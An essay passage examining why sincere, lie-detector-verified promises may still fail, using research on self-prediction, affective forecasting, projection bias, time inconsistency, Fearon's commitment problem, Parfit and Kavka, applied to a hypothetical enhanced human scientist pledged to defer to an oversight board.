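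Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) describe two of their experiments in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, and in both, people's predictions followed their intentions more closely than their behavior did. In the first, students predicted how likely they were to donate blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Their predictions closely followed the strength of their intentions. Overall, 20% donated, and the donation rate rose much less with intention than the predictions implied. In the second, the researchers asked people to take part in a later online survey for a student's project, telling some that their help was crucial and others only that it would be useful. Those told that their help was crucial formed stronger intentions and predicted higher chances of taking part, but the appeal had relatively little effect on how many did. A reminder just before the survey opened had a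 substantial effect on participation and almost none on predictions.

Selectors would presumably tell candidates that the future of humanity may depend on their promise. By Koehler and Poon's account, this would raise candidates' sincere confidence more than it would raise their reliability. A routine arrangement, such as a system that sends every result to the board unless someone stops it, might do more for reliability without changing candidates' confidence. Candidates may not see why they need one. Dunning describes a study in which people thought a service that gave savings tips and monitored their spending would help others but do almost nothing for them, because they believed their own success depended on how much they meant to save. The service made a random sample of participants about 11% more likely to meet their goals.

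Koehler and Poon's theory does not claim that people forget about obstacles. Poon and colleagues tested that idea and did not find support for it. They asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish the project they had just bought supplies for within 30 days, then contacted them again afterwards. The 130 who replied had given an average estimate of 92%, and 75% said they had finished. In a telephone survey about projects and outings that people had not yet started, 266 people gave an average estimate of 67%, and three months later 31% had done what they named.

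Participants who had to rate the likely obstacles and competing demands before making their forecasts predicted no lower than other participants did. The telephone respondents did not rate the obstacles as more serious in hindsight than they had in advance, and a statistical model that gave the obstacle ratings extra weight predicted no better than the forecasts alone. So people did notice obstacles and allow for them to some extent, but they failed to rely less on their own determination. Respondents over 40 were no better at this than younger ones.

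An examiner might therefore gain little by asking a candidate to list everything that could tempt her to break her promise. She could give an intelligent list, and the detector would show that she meant every item, but she might still be as confident as before that she would keep her promise.

### When the forecast is too gloomy, or still useful

People sometimes behave better than they predict. For *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave one group a maths task on which they could cheat, and asked a separate group how much they would cheat on it. The people who had the chance cheated significantly less than the others predicted of themselves. They also showed more physical arousal, measured by sweating and changes in heart rhythm, and the paper attributes the difference to this arousal. Other researchers found the same gap when they repeated the task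 with much larger samples in Canada and the United States, but not when they used a different test of honesty.

This result fits the harassment study better than it first appears to. In both, the real situation caused feelings that people did not have when predicting their behavior. Fear kept job applicants from objecting, and something like unease seems to have kept test-takers from cheating. Whether people behave better or worse than they predict would then depend on what the missing feeling pushes them to do. When the time comes to act, Ruth might find that defying her colleagues feels much worse than she had imagined. But she probably wouldn't feel that alarm about simply not sending something, particularly if she thought withholding it was the decent thing to do.

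Culture also affects how well people predict their own conduct. Dunning and his colleagues asked children at a summer school on Mallorca how many sweets they would give away to other children, and a week later asked them to do it. Children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, exactly as many as they had predicted.

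Even inflated forecasts can help selectors compare candidates. If everyone overstates their chance of voting by 20 points, the people who say 95% will still turn out more often than the people who say 60%. In *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that self-predictions were more inflated than predictions about others, but better distinguished the people who went on to act from those who didn't. Similarly, among the hardware-store shoppers, 85% of the 87 who had put their chances at 100% finished the project, compared with about 56% of the other 43.

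People are only slightly better than outsiders at predicting their own conduct, however. In one of the voting studies that Dunning cites, people's own forecasts correlated with whether they voted at 0.51, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Forecasts by fellow students who knew five facts about the person's view of the election reached 0.48. When the behaviour is important and the outsider knows the person well, the outsider's prediction tends to be more accurate. Parents and roommates, for example, predict how long students' romances will last better than the students do. Selectors with a perfect lie detector might therefore do well to question the candidate's former colleagues with it too.

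In the daffodil study, 83% of the students said they would buy a daffodil and 43% did. Even if every buyer had said yes beforehand, only about half of the people who said yes bought one. In that case, nobody who said no bought one. A candidate who sincerely admits that she might not hand over the results therefore gives the selectors more information than one who sincerely says that she will.

### A promise for life

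None of these experiments lasted longer than a few months. Marriage is the most common lifelong promise, and couples usually make it sincerely. Baker and Emery (1993), in *When Every Relationship Is Above Average*, surveyed people in a Virginia city who had recently applied for a licence to marry for the first time. When they answered, 95% were already married, most for less than two months. Their median estimate of the share of American couples who would divorce was 50%, which was about right at the time, but their median estimate of their own chance of divorce was 0%.

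Baker and Emery did not follow these couples, so nobody knows how many stayed together. Only half of the people they wrote to replied, and those may have been the happier half. Many of the people who said 0% may have been right, but if they divorced at anything near the national rate, a large share were wrong, and the wedding-day detector would have passed nearly everyone. A 14-week course in family law barely changed law students' predictions about their own marriages.

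Very few of the newlyweds had taken precautions or wanted to, and only 1.5% showed any interest in a prenuptial agreement about money. People who are certain they will keep a promise see no reason to plan for breaking it. A candidate who is certain of her loyalty may likewise see safeguards as a formality or an insult.

### Deciding instead of predicting

The philosopher Berislav Marušić would say that the newlyweds were not making a statistical mistake. His book *Evidence and Agency* (2015) is about promises that people have reason to think they may break, such as a promise to be faithful for life. Someone who makes such a promise seems to be ignoring the evidence if she believes she will keep it, and seems insincere if she believes there is a good chance she won't. Yet people make such promises all the time, and value them.

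Marušić's solution draws on Jean-Paul Sartre. If an action is up to me, I can settle whether I will do it by making up my mind, rather than by looking at my record or at what other people do. Reasons for deciding are different from reasons for predicting, so if doing it matters enough to me, I can reasonably believe that I will, even though an observer with the same evidence should doubt it. On this view, a bride who replied "50%" would be treating her own fidelity as something that might happen to her, and her husband could fairly ask whether she had meant the vow.

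This seems right about what it is like to promise, and it explains why so many newlyweds said 0% while knowing the national figure. But it doesn't explain their answers about custody. More than 95% of the women expected to get primary custody if they had children and divorced, and so did more than 40% of the men. They can't all be right, and resolve wouldn't help, because a court makes the decision. Since the newlyweds were optimistic even about an outcome they didn't control, at least some of their confidence about the marriage was probably ordinary optimism too.

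Suppose that Marušić is right about Ruth. When she says "I will hand over the results" and passes, her belief is reasonable because she has decided to do it, and the detector has confirmed her decision. The selectors can't rely on that reason, because whether Ruth sends the file is not up to them. They have to predict what she will do from evidence, which includes her decision and the record of other people who decided things just as firmly.

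Marušić thinks that someone who receives a promise can trust the person who made it instead of calculating the odds. In his view, to trust people is to treat them as answerable for what they do, rather than to predict their behavior as one would a machine's. A husband who looked up the odds that his wife would be faithful would be failing to trust her, and this might damage the marriage. People who know that others regard them as a risk may also feel less bound by their word.

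A husband who trusts his wife risks mostly his own happiness. Selectors who trusted Ruth in the same way would be taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who never heard her promise and have no relationship with her to protect. They are more like pension fund trustees, who may like and believe a borrower but must still ask how often such loans go unpaid. The selectors can speak to Ruth as someone who has made up her mind and still design the project for the possibility that she changes it.

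Baker and Emery also tested how well people judge someone they trust. Their respondents estimated, fairly accurately, that only 40% of parents who win child support receive all of it, but 98% expected their own spouse to pay in full if they ever needed it.

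## Forecasting one's future feelings and wants

When Ruth told the examiner that she would hand every result to the board, she was partly predicting what she would want six years later. Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings affective forecasting, and they have found several ways people get it wrong. Some of these mistakes would make a candidate too sure of her own loyalty. Others would make her doubt it too much, which may lead the selectors to reject a good candidate but doesn't let a dangerous one through.

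### How long people expect to feel bad

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports the classic studies. In one, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas estimated how happy they would be in the years after winning or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The psychologists compared these estimates with the reported happiness of 67 people whose cases the university had already decided. On a seven-point scale, the assistant professors expected to average 3.4 over the first five years after a refusal, but people refused within the past five years reported 4.7. The assistant professors also overestimated how happy they would be in the first five years after winning tenure (5.9, against a reported 5.2). Their estimates for six to ten years after either decision were about right.

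Only seven of the people who replied had been refused tenure in the previous five years, and the people who predicted their feelings were not the ones who reported them. Those who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, so that the people refused were mostly those who didn't much mind. To rule this out, the psychologists also questioned the same people twice. They stopped 57 voters leaving a campus polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them a month after George W. Bush had beaten Ann Richards. Richards's supporters had expected their happiness to fall from 5.0 to 4.1 if she lost, but it was 5.3. They had also expected their low opinion of Bush not to change, but their rating of him rose from 2.9 to 3.6, although he had not yet taken office.

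Psychologists usually give two reasons for these overestimates. The first is focalism, thinking about the event and little else. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives the example of people who imagine winning the lottery and think of their new freedom but forget the tax and the relatives asking for money. The second is what Gilbert and his colleagues call immune neglect. People have many ways of making a bad event bearable, such as deciding that they never wanted the job they didn't get, but they don't foresee using them. Gilbert and his colleagues think these defences work only if people don't notice them, which would explain why people leave them out of their forecasts.

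Immune neglect should affect only forecasts of bad feelings, since people don't need defending from good ones. The paper's first three studies roughly fit this prediction, with overestimates that were substantial for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and close to zero for good ones. Other researchers have found overestimates for good events too, though *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* describes them as somewhat smaller.

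### The dispute over the bias

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that much of the overestimate comes from how researchers ask the question. In a typical study, people first imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later, researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event. Levine and her colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when the event is on their minds, so the prediction and the later report would be about different feelings.

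Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, psychologists asked students how happy they would be a few days after each possible result. After Obama won, they asked some students how happy they were in general and others how happy they were about his victory. McCain supporters in the first group were nearly one and a half standard deviations happier than they had predicted, while those in the second group were as unhappy as they had predicted. Across supporters of both candidates, the correlation between predicted and later feelings was 0.30 for students asked about their happiness in general and 0.89 for those asked about the result. In a separate study, at least three quarters of the students who answered the "in general" question said they had thought it was about the election result.

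To make the question clearer, Levine and her colleagues then asked students how they would feel about a disappointing exam grade, and whether it would affect their overall mood, before asking how happy they would be in general. This cut the overestimate by two thirds, so misreading the question explains only part of the bias.

Their review of 84 earlier studies found a large average overestimate, of 0.80 standard deviations, when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay. The average was 0.37 when they asked about the event itself after a delay, and almost exactly zero when they asked about it immediately. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the review had left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and pooled conditions designed to produce opposite results. They recalculated the 0.37 as 0.53, and the near-zero average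 as 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

Each of these averages came from only seven studies, so a few coding decisions could change it a lot. In reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that the overestimate for general happiness remained the largest whichever figures were used. It also reported a new experiment using a newspaper story about a child's death. People who read a summary predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, and their average was 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who read the full story and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.3, which was not a statistically significant difference. Others watched a neutral two-minute video between reading the story and rating their feelings. They averaged 2.9, so the distraction seems to have removed about a third of the feeling.

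More recent work mostly supports a middle position. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the idea that people generally misjudge the intensity of their feelings "too simple", because studies have found underestimates and accurate forecasts as well. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 adults predict their moods and then rate them up to nine times a day for a week. Participants could tell which days would be better or worse than usual for them. They overestimated the next day's good feelings by about 3 points out of 100 and its bad feelings by about 6, but they overestimated their bad feelings for the whole week by 16. Stavrova et al. (2026), who surveyed Democrats and Republicans seven times for *Trajectories of psychological outcomes during the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, describe earlier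 findings on how much elections affect well-being as mixed.

### Expecting too much of power, or of guilt

A candidate for enhancement who overestimates how good power would feel will also overestimate the temptation to keep it, so she will tell the examiner that she isn't sure of herself. The selectors may wrongly reject her for being too cautious, but her pledge is no less reliable. If she overestimated the pleasure only slightly, as people seem to do with good events, she would hardly differ from anyone else.

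Overestimating future guilt can help deter someone from breaking a promise. Suppose Ruth expects that breaking hers would make her miserable for years. If she is like the assistant professors, she would recover sooner, partly by finding reasons to justify what she did. Her mistaken forecast still protects the board, because the guilt she expects deters her when she decides. But this protection may not last after a first small breach. If she holds back a minor result and notices a week later that she feels fine, she will expect less guilt the next time.

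The same error can also work against the board. On the day of the vote, Ruth may expect that sending the design to a government she considers reckless would trouble her for a long time. She might come to terms with the government much sooner than she thinks, just as Richards's supporters warmed to Bush within a month. But she will decide based on her forecast, which gives her a reason to keep the file. The error matters less if she refuses out of concern for what the government would do with the design, since her own peace of mind then plays little part.

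The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists two other findings that matter for a promise that has to last for years. The first is "future anhedonia", the belief that one's feelings will be weaker in the future than they are now. A candidate who believes this would underrate a temptation because it is six years off. The second is that intense feelings tend to fade faster than mild ones. Ruth might therefore get over a furious row with the board sooner than a mild, steady irritation at having to explain everything twice. But if an examiner asked what could turn her against the board, she would probably think only of the row.

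Levine's findings are somewhat reassuring for selectors. People seem to predict their feelings fairly well for moments when the event is on their minds, and Ruth will be thinking hard about the file when she decides whether to send it. But the participants in these studies were predicting reactions to familiar events such as elections and exam grades, and they only had to report their feelings, not act against them.

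### Calm people predicting heated moments

People also make the opposite mistake and underrate feelings they don't currently have. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot–cold empathy gap. In a "cold" state, when people are calm, fed and comfortable, they underrate how much hunger, pain, craving, fear or anger will change what they want. In a "hot" state, when they have one of these feelings, they tend to forget that it will pass.

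Experience doesn't seem to correct this. In *Altered States* (2007), Gary Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people under treatment for heroin addiction how much they would value an extra dose of their substitute drug, to be received several days later. They valued it much more highly when they were craving, just before their scheduled dose, than just after that dose. Even people who knew craving so well seemed unable to imagine it fully once it had passed.

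This kind of gap can also affect what people think they would do to others. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), Dan Ariely and Loewenstein asked male students about sexual choices, some while aroused and some while not. The aroused students were more willing to say they would do morally questionable things to get sex, such as continuing to press a date who had said no. The sample was small, and the experiment shows only how arousal changed what the students said they would do.

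The gap makes a calm interview a poor place to ask about heated moments. Most of the women who calmly imagined a harassing job interview, for example, did not predict feeling afraid. Moeck and her colleagues mention research in which people underestimated how bad it feels to be excluded by others. Exclusion could test a loyalty pledge. Suppose everyone on Ruth's team thinks the board has gone mad, and sending the file would mean a year of eating lunch alone for her. In the examination room she would sincerely say she could live with that.

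It is less clear how well the evidence applies to an attachment to power that grows slowly. Hunger and craving are bodily states that come and go within hours, whereas someone who has controlled a project for six years may calmly want to keep controlling it. The gap therefore threatens a pledge most when someone has to keep it during a fright, a quarrel or a moment of triumph.

### Overrating one's self-restraint

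People may overestimate their ability to resist a temptation even when they know it is coming. Loran Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt named this mistake in *The Restraint Bias* (2009). In one of their experiments, people entering or leaving a university cafeteria chose a snack to take away. If they brought it back uneaten a week later, they would win money and keep the snack. Those who had just eaten chose snacks they liked better and more often failed to bring them back.

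In another experiment, researchers gave smokers a sham test and told some that they had high self-control and others that they had little. The smokers then had to watch a film about smoking without having a cigarette. They could earn more by choosing a harder version of the task. The easiest was to leave the cigarette in another room, and the hardest was to hold it unlit in the mouth. Those told they had high self-control chose harder versions, and about three times as many of them smoked as in the other group. The researchers also followed people who had recently quit smoking. Those who were most confident of their self-control put themselves in more tempting situations, and more of them had relapsed a few months later.

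The samples were small, and the study of people who had quit compared groups that may have differed in other ways. Still, the sham test closely resembles what the selectors would be doing. A candidate who passes a perfect lie detector may think it has confirmed that she can be trusted. She may then reasonably conclude that she can handle sole access to the design, or that she doesn't need a colleague to check her work. The test would then have weakened her pledge by exposing her to more temptation, even if she resists it as strongly as before. The selectors could reduce this effect by telling her that the device has confirmed only that she believes what she said.

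### Expecting to want what one wants now

Loewenstein and two other economists, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, described a more general form of the hot–cold gap in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). People usually know which way their tastes will change, but they underrate how far. Someone who shops on a full stomach knows that she will be hungry later and still buys too little. In its simplest form, the idea is a weighted average:

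predicted utility = (1 − α) × future utility + α × present utility

Utility is a number for how much something is worth to a person. "Future utility" is what the thing will be worth to her later, and "present utility" is what it would be worth to her if her tastes stayed as they are. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes her tastes will never change.

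Suppose that keeping control of the project is worth 10 to Ruth today, when she has never had any control, and will be worth 100 to her in six years. If α is 0.5, she predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Keeping her promise is worth 60 to her, both now and later, so she sincerely expects to keep it and passes the test. Six years later, control is worth 100 to her and she doesn't want to keep the promise. She would have passed even if asked whether she had allowed for control becoming more attractive, because she expected its value to rise from 10 to 55.

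Her mistake depends on the size of α. If α were one third, she would predict 70, see that she would come to prefer control, and have to admit it. Above about 0.44, she would not foresee the change. Measuring α is hard, but *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), by Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang, used sales of winter clothing to estimate it at roughly a third to a half. People who ordered on unusually cold days were more likely to return the clothes, as though they had bought for that day's weather. Nobody knows whether people misjudge their future feelings about power to the same degree, but if they do, some candidates like Ruth would foresee the change and others would not.

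Whether Ruth is wrong about herself also depends on the size of the temptation. With α at 0.5, she is wrong only if control will be worth between 60 and 110 to her. Below 60, she keeps her promise, as she predicted. If control were going to be worth 120, she would predict 65 and say that she expected to break her promise. In this model, people fail to foresee giving in to moderately large temptations, but they can predict giving in to enormous ones even with a biased forecast.

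Repeated testing works well against this error when the change is gradual. Suppose that the value Ruth puts on control climbs steadily from 10 to 100. Once it passes 20, her forecast of its final value passes 60, and she would honestly tell the examiner that she no longer expects to keep her word. The promise is then still worth three times as much to her as control, so the board would have time to act while she was still willing to cooperate. If the change comes all at once, for example on the day the design first works, the board gets no such warning.

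Projection can also make candidates look worse than they are. Suppose an ambitious young man values control at 100 now, but will find it tedious after a few years and value it at 10. With α at 0.5, he too predicts that he will value it at 55. If keeping his promise is worth 50 to him, he honestly says that he would probably break it, and the selectors reject someone who would have gladly given up control.

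The formula assumes that the value of control will rise, which needs to be tested in experiments that give people power. It also assumes that Ruth has some idea of her future tastes to average with her present ones, which may not be true for an experience she cannot imagine beforehand. And it treats her promise as one more thing to weigh. If Ruth regards the promise as settling the matter, she might want control at 100 and still hand over the file, so she could misjudge her future wants and still correctly predict her conduct.

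### Expecting to stay the same person

People seem to misjudge how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some to describe their personality, values or preferences as they had been ten years earlier, and others to predict what they would be ten years later. At every age, people remembered more change than others of about the same age predicted. Forty-year-olds thought they had changed a good deal since thirty, while thirty-year-olds expected to change much less by forty.

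In a further study, the psychologists asked people how much they would pay to see a band perform. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

The psychologists compared some people's predictions with other people's memories instead of following the same people for ten years, which weakens the result. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, particularly if they like to think they have improved. The psychologists checked this for personality against a long-running American study that had measured people twice, about a decade apart, and found an amount of change similar to what people remembered. That check did not cover values, which matter more for loyalty.

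For statistical reasons, the gap between predicted and remembered change can also look like an illusion when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that half of a group will move one point up a scale over ten years and half one point down, and nobody knows which way they will go. Each person's best prediction is "the same as now", so the average predicted change is zero, but ten years later the average size of the remembered change is one point. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, since someone who admits that her taste may change in any direction should pay less for a ticket ten years ahead. But the prices were hypothetical, and old favourites may have stopped being good.

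If people do underestimate how much they will change, that matters for a pledge for life. Gregg Van Ryzin found the same pattern in public service professionals' motives for their work (2016). Those motives are probably closer to a candidate's reasons for deferring to a board than her taste in music is. Unforeseen change can also be for the better. Long-term studies find that, on average, people become more conscientious and agreeable through early and middle adulthood, so a young candidate who expects to stay as she is may be underrating her future reliability. But these averages are weak evidence about how a person will change while holding unusual power.

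An examiner could ask a candidate how much her convictions have changed over the past ten years and how much she expects them to change over the next ten. She may sincerely answer "a great deal" and "hardly at all", and the detector would pass both answers. Unless she can explain why the next decade should be so different, the selectors would do better to expect her convictions to change about as much as she says they already have, or somewhat less, since people exaggerate how much they have changed.

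## Honest promises that stop making sense to the promiser

Ruth can promise honestly and later break her word even if she isn't deceiving herself, forecasts her feelings accurately and never changes her values. Her circumstances may change so much that keeping the promise no longer makes sense to her.

### The same conscience in two situations

Suppose, as a rough rule, that people keep a promise when the pull of conscience plus the expected penalty for breaking it is at least as great as the gain from breaking it. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

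At first Ruth is one of many biologists on the project. She could gain something by holding back a result and publishing it under her own name, but colleagues would probably notice and the board could easily replace her. Six years later the board can hardly punish the only person who understands the design, and keeping the file would give her sole control of it. In invented units, her position changes like this:

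| | Conscience | Expected penalty | Gain from breaking the promise | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she has power | 5 | 10 | 8 | Keeps it (15 against 8) |
| After she has power | 5 | 1 | 20 | Breaks it (6 against 20) |

Her conscience weighs 5 both when she makes the promise and when she breaks it. If the examiner asked on either day whether she felt bound by it, she would say yes and pass. Either the new penalty or the new gain would have been enough to make her break it. With the old penalty and the new gain, her conscience and the penalty would total 15 against a gain of 20. With the new penalty and the old gain, they would total 6 against 8.

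Before Ruth had power, the penalty for breaking the promise was enough to outweigh the gain, so even someone with no conscience would have kept it. The selectors therefore can't infer from a spotless record in a junior post whether she has a conscience. To hand over the file six years later, she would need a conscience of at least 19.

The gain can be unselfish. If Ruth thinks the reckless government would start a war with the design, most of the 20 may represent lives she expects to save. Her conscience then gives her reasons both to keep the promise and to break it, and a more scrupulous person might be more likely to break it.

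Selectors can do little about the strength of Ruth's conscience, but the project's designers can change the other two numbers. If a second team also understood the design, the board could replace her, and an expected penalty of 15 would be enough to make her keep her promise.

### Plans that people abandon

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who makes the best possible spending plan today will follow it later if he is free to reconsider. He showed that if the weight the person gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, he will usually abandon the plan, even when his income and desires turn out exactly as expected. Economists call this time inconsistency.

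Suppose a woman values money she can have today in full and money she will get on any later day at half. She can have £60 in 100 days or £100 in 101 days. Today she values these at £30 and £50, so she plans to wait for the £100. On the hundredth day she values the £60 in full and the £100 still at £50, so she takes the £60. She knew the sums and the dates all along. Strotz proved that plans survive this kind of reconsideration only when people discount the future at a constant rate, meaning that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

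Deferring to a board involves a similar choice. If Ruth wins a dispute by keeping the file, she gets what she wants at once, while the benefits of a project whose members obey their overseers arrive slowly. Six years before a dispute, she can honestly judge that those benefits matter more than winning any one dispute, then judge the opposite when the dispute happens.

According to Strotz, people who notice this about themselves can either precommit or plan consistently. Precommitting means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz did this by taking his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest he gave up. Planning consistently means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. If Ruth planned consistently, she might tell the examiner that she would hand over ordinary results but couldn't promise to hand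 over the last one. That would help the selectors more than a sincere promise to hand over everything.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that government policy can be time-inconsistent even when policymakers have fixed goals that everyone shares and take the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) remarks in *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints about governments run by greedy despots are no surprise, but here the trouble arises without a despot.

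In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and says that it won't build dams to protect any. If people build there anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy. People can work this out in advance, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Nobody's goals have changed, but once the houses are there, the government has no reason to consider how the expectation of dams affected people's decisions to build. They conclude that governments do better by following rules, such as a law against building on the plain, than by choosing the best action each time.

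Ruth's board could make the same mistake. Suppose its members announce that they will dismiss anyone who withholds a result. If Ruth then withholds one, dismissing her would leave the project without its only expert and wouldn't bring back the file, so the board would do better to keep her. Its members could pass a lie detector test when they made the threat, but if Ruth has thought this through, she expects almost no penalty. The 10 could fall to 1 this way without anybody becoming more lenient. Cutting off Ruth's access automatically would work better than a threat that somebody has to decide to carry out.

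### Distrust between states with nothing to hide

Lie detection would solve some problems of trust but not others, and a theory about the causes of war helps to separate them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) reasons that because war is costly, two states in a dispute should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He argues that rational leaders fail to reach one for two main reasons.

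Leaders know things about their own strength and determination that the other side doesn't, and they have reasons to misrepresent them. In 1904 Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese couldn't convince the Russians by announcing how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plans would have made the plans less likely to work. With a perfect lie detector, the chief of staff could have shown that he believed what he said about the odds without revealing any plans, though the Russians might still have thought him mistaken.

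The second is what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which one side will have reason to break the agreement later. In his account, "states have no private information and motivations never change", and they distrust each other because of their situation.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year, and both value each year's share at 90% of the previous year's, so holding the territory for ever is worth 10. The older power has a 70% chance of winning a war today. Its neighbour is growing fast, so from next year that chance will be 30%. Its losses from fighting would be 2, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the older power. Keeping 60% of the territory for ever would be worth 6, and the neighbour would also rather have the other 40% than fight.

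But next year the neighbour could demand 90%. The older power would accept, because fighting would then be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, the same as keeping 10% for ever. Even if the older power got the whole territory this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to it, against 5 for fighting. So it attacks, although both sides would have preferred the 60–40 split. It would attack even if the neighbour's ruler passed a lie detector test when he said he preferred that split to war.

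Fearon sees something like this in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army would keep growing, and Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria would not attack first. Fearon thinks nobody would have bothered to propose such a deal, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into pushing harder, whatever its leaders had wanted before. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's causes of war to a state close to building superintelligence, and treats commitment as the larger problem.

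Before the enhancement, the selectors are like the declining state in Fearon's model, because they can still turn Ruth away. Afterwards she is the stronger party. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than an attack. Ruth likewise wouldn't need to stage a coup, because she could ask for a little more say each year and the board would have to agree. Selectors who foresaw this might refuse to enhance anyone, even if they and the candidates would all be better off with an enhancement and a kept promise.

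Fearon points out that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. The board could do the equivalent by enhancing some of its own advisers at the same time as Ruth, so that she never became much stronger than the people she answers to.

Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as who sits on a throne. He finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for conflict, because states can usually trade concessions on other matters, take turns or leave the choice to chance. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems too. Ruth's file may look indivisible, since she either sends it or doesn't, but she and the board could agree in advance to let an outside arbitrator settle the hardest cases. The board would then have to trust her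 to accept a ruling she hated.

### Ideals that fade

A promise can also lapse because the promiser's values change. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. If he loses his ideals and makes that request, he says, she should regard the man making it as only his "corrupted later self".

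The young man could pass a sincerity test when he says he intends to give the land away, and also when he says he might not want to in twenty years. His doubt makes him the safer choice because it has led him to arrange for the peasants to get the land whatever he later wants.

Parfit asks whether the landowner's wife could refuse him in middle age. People can usually release others from promises made to them. An addict who begs for the cigarettes he made a friend promise to withhold is an exception because addiction impairs his judgement, but the landowner has no such impairment. Parfit suggests that the wife might see her promise as one made to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

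Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the older man is a separate self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. Parfit concedes that a person may be able to bind only his present self. Beck adds that the wife has also aged twenty years, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be the person who promised. He concludes that if Parfit were right, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise.

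If power or enhancement changed Ruth's values deeply, she could use Beck's argument herself and say that a different person had made the promise. The Russian's document transfers his land whether or not he is still the same person, unless his wife agrees to revoke it. A middle-aged landowner can always tell his wife that he has simply grown up, and sometimes he will be right. A board that held a power Ruth couldn't take back would be in the wife's position. Ruth would bring it excellent arguments for releasing her from the promise, and its members would have to decide whether she had become corrupt or had understood something they hadn't.

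### Whether a clear-sighted person could promise sincerely

The detector may be more useful against changed circumstances than these examples suggest. If Ruth can see that she will have no good reason to keep her promise, she may be unable to mean it, and so would fail the test. The philosopher Gregory Kavka gives the best-known argument for this in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983).

A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, she will have the money by ten tomorrow morning. She is then free to change her mind.

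She can't get the money by planning to change her mind later, because then she doesn't intend to drink the toxin. At midnight she also knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention, or could do so only with extreme difficulty. On his view, reasons for action limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

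Candidates for enhancement face a similar timetable. They would be enhanced because of what they intend on the day of the test, but they would have to act on that intention years later, when nobody could take the enhancement back. If Kavka is right, a schemer can't pass by sincerely intending to obey while planning to change her mind, and neither can a candidate with a conscience of 5 who has worked out that she would end up weighing 6 against 20.

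The people who passed would include those with a conscience of 19 or more, but also those who hadn't worked it out. Ruth may have pictured only the ordinary disputes of a junior biologist. Or she may think there is one chance in ten that she will ever be the only person who understands the design. Then she can honestly say she expects to keep her promise, and she would be right nine times out of ten, but the selectors are mainly worried about the one chance in ten that she would break it.

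An examiner could therefore describe that tenth case to her in detail and ask what she would do. Some candidates who had sincerely made the general promise would hesitate, and a perfect detector would expose any who hid their hesitation. How well this works depends on how accurately the examiner can describe a situation that only someone much more intelligent will face.

Unlike the toxin drinker, Ruth has promised other people, which gives her another reason to keep her word. Kavka mentions such a promise as one way to earn the million, along with signing a contract to give all one's money to a hated political party if one doesn't drink. The billionaire's terms forbid such tricks, but selectors would want candidates to use them, because they give a clear-sighted person a reason to do what she says.

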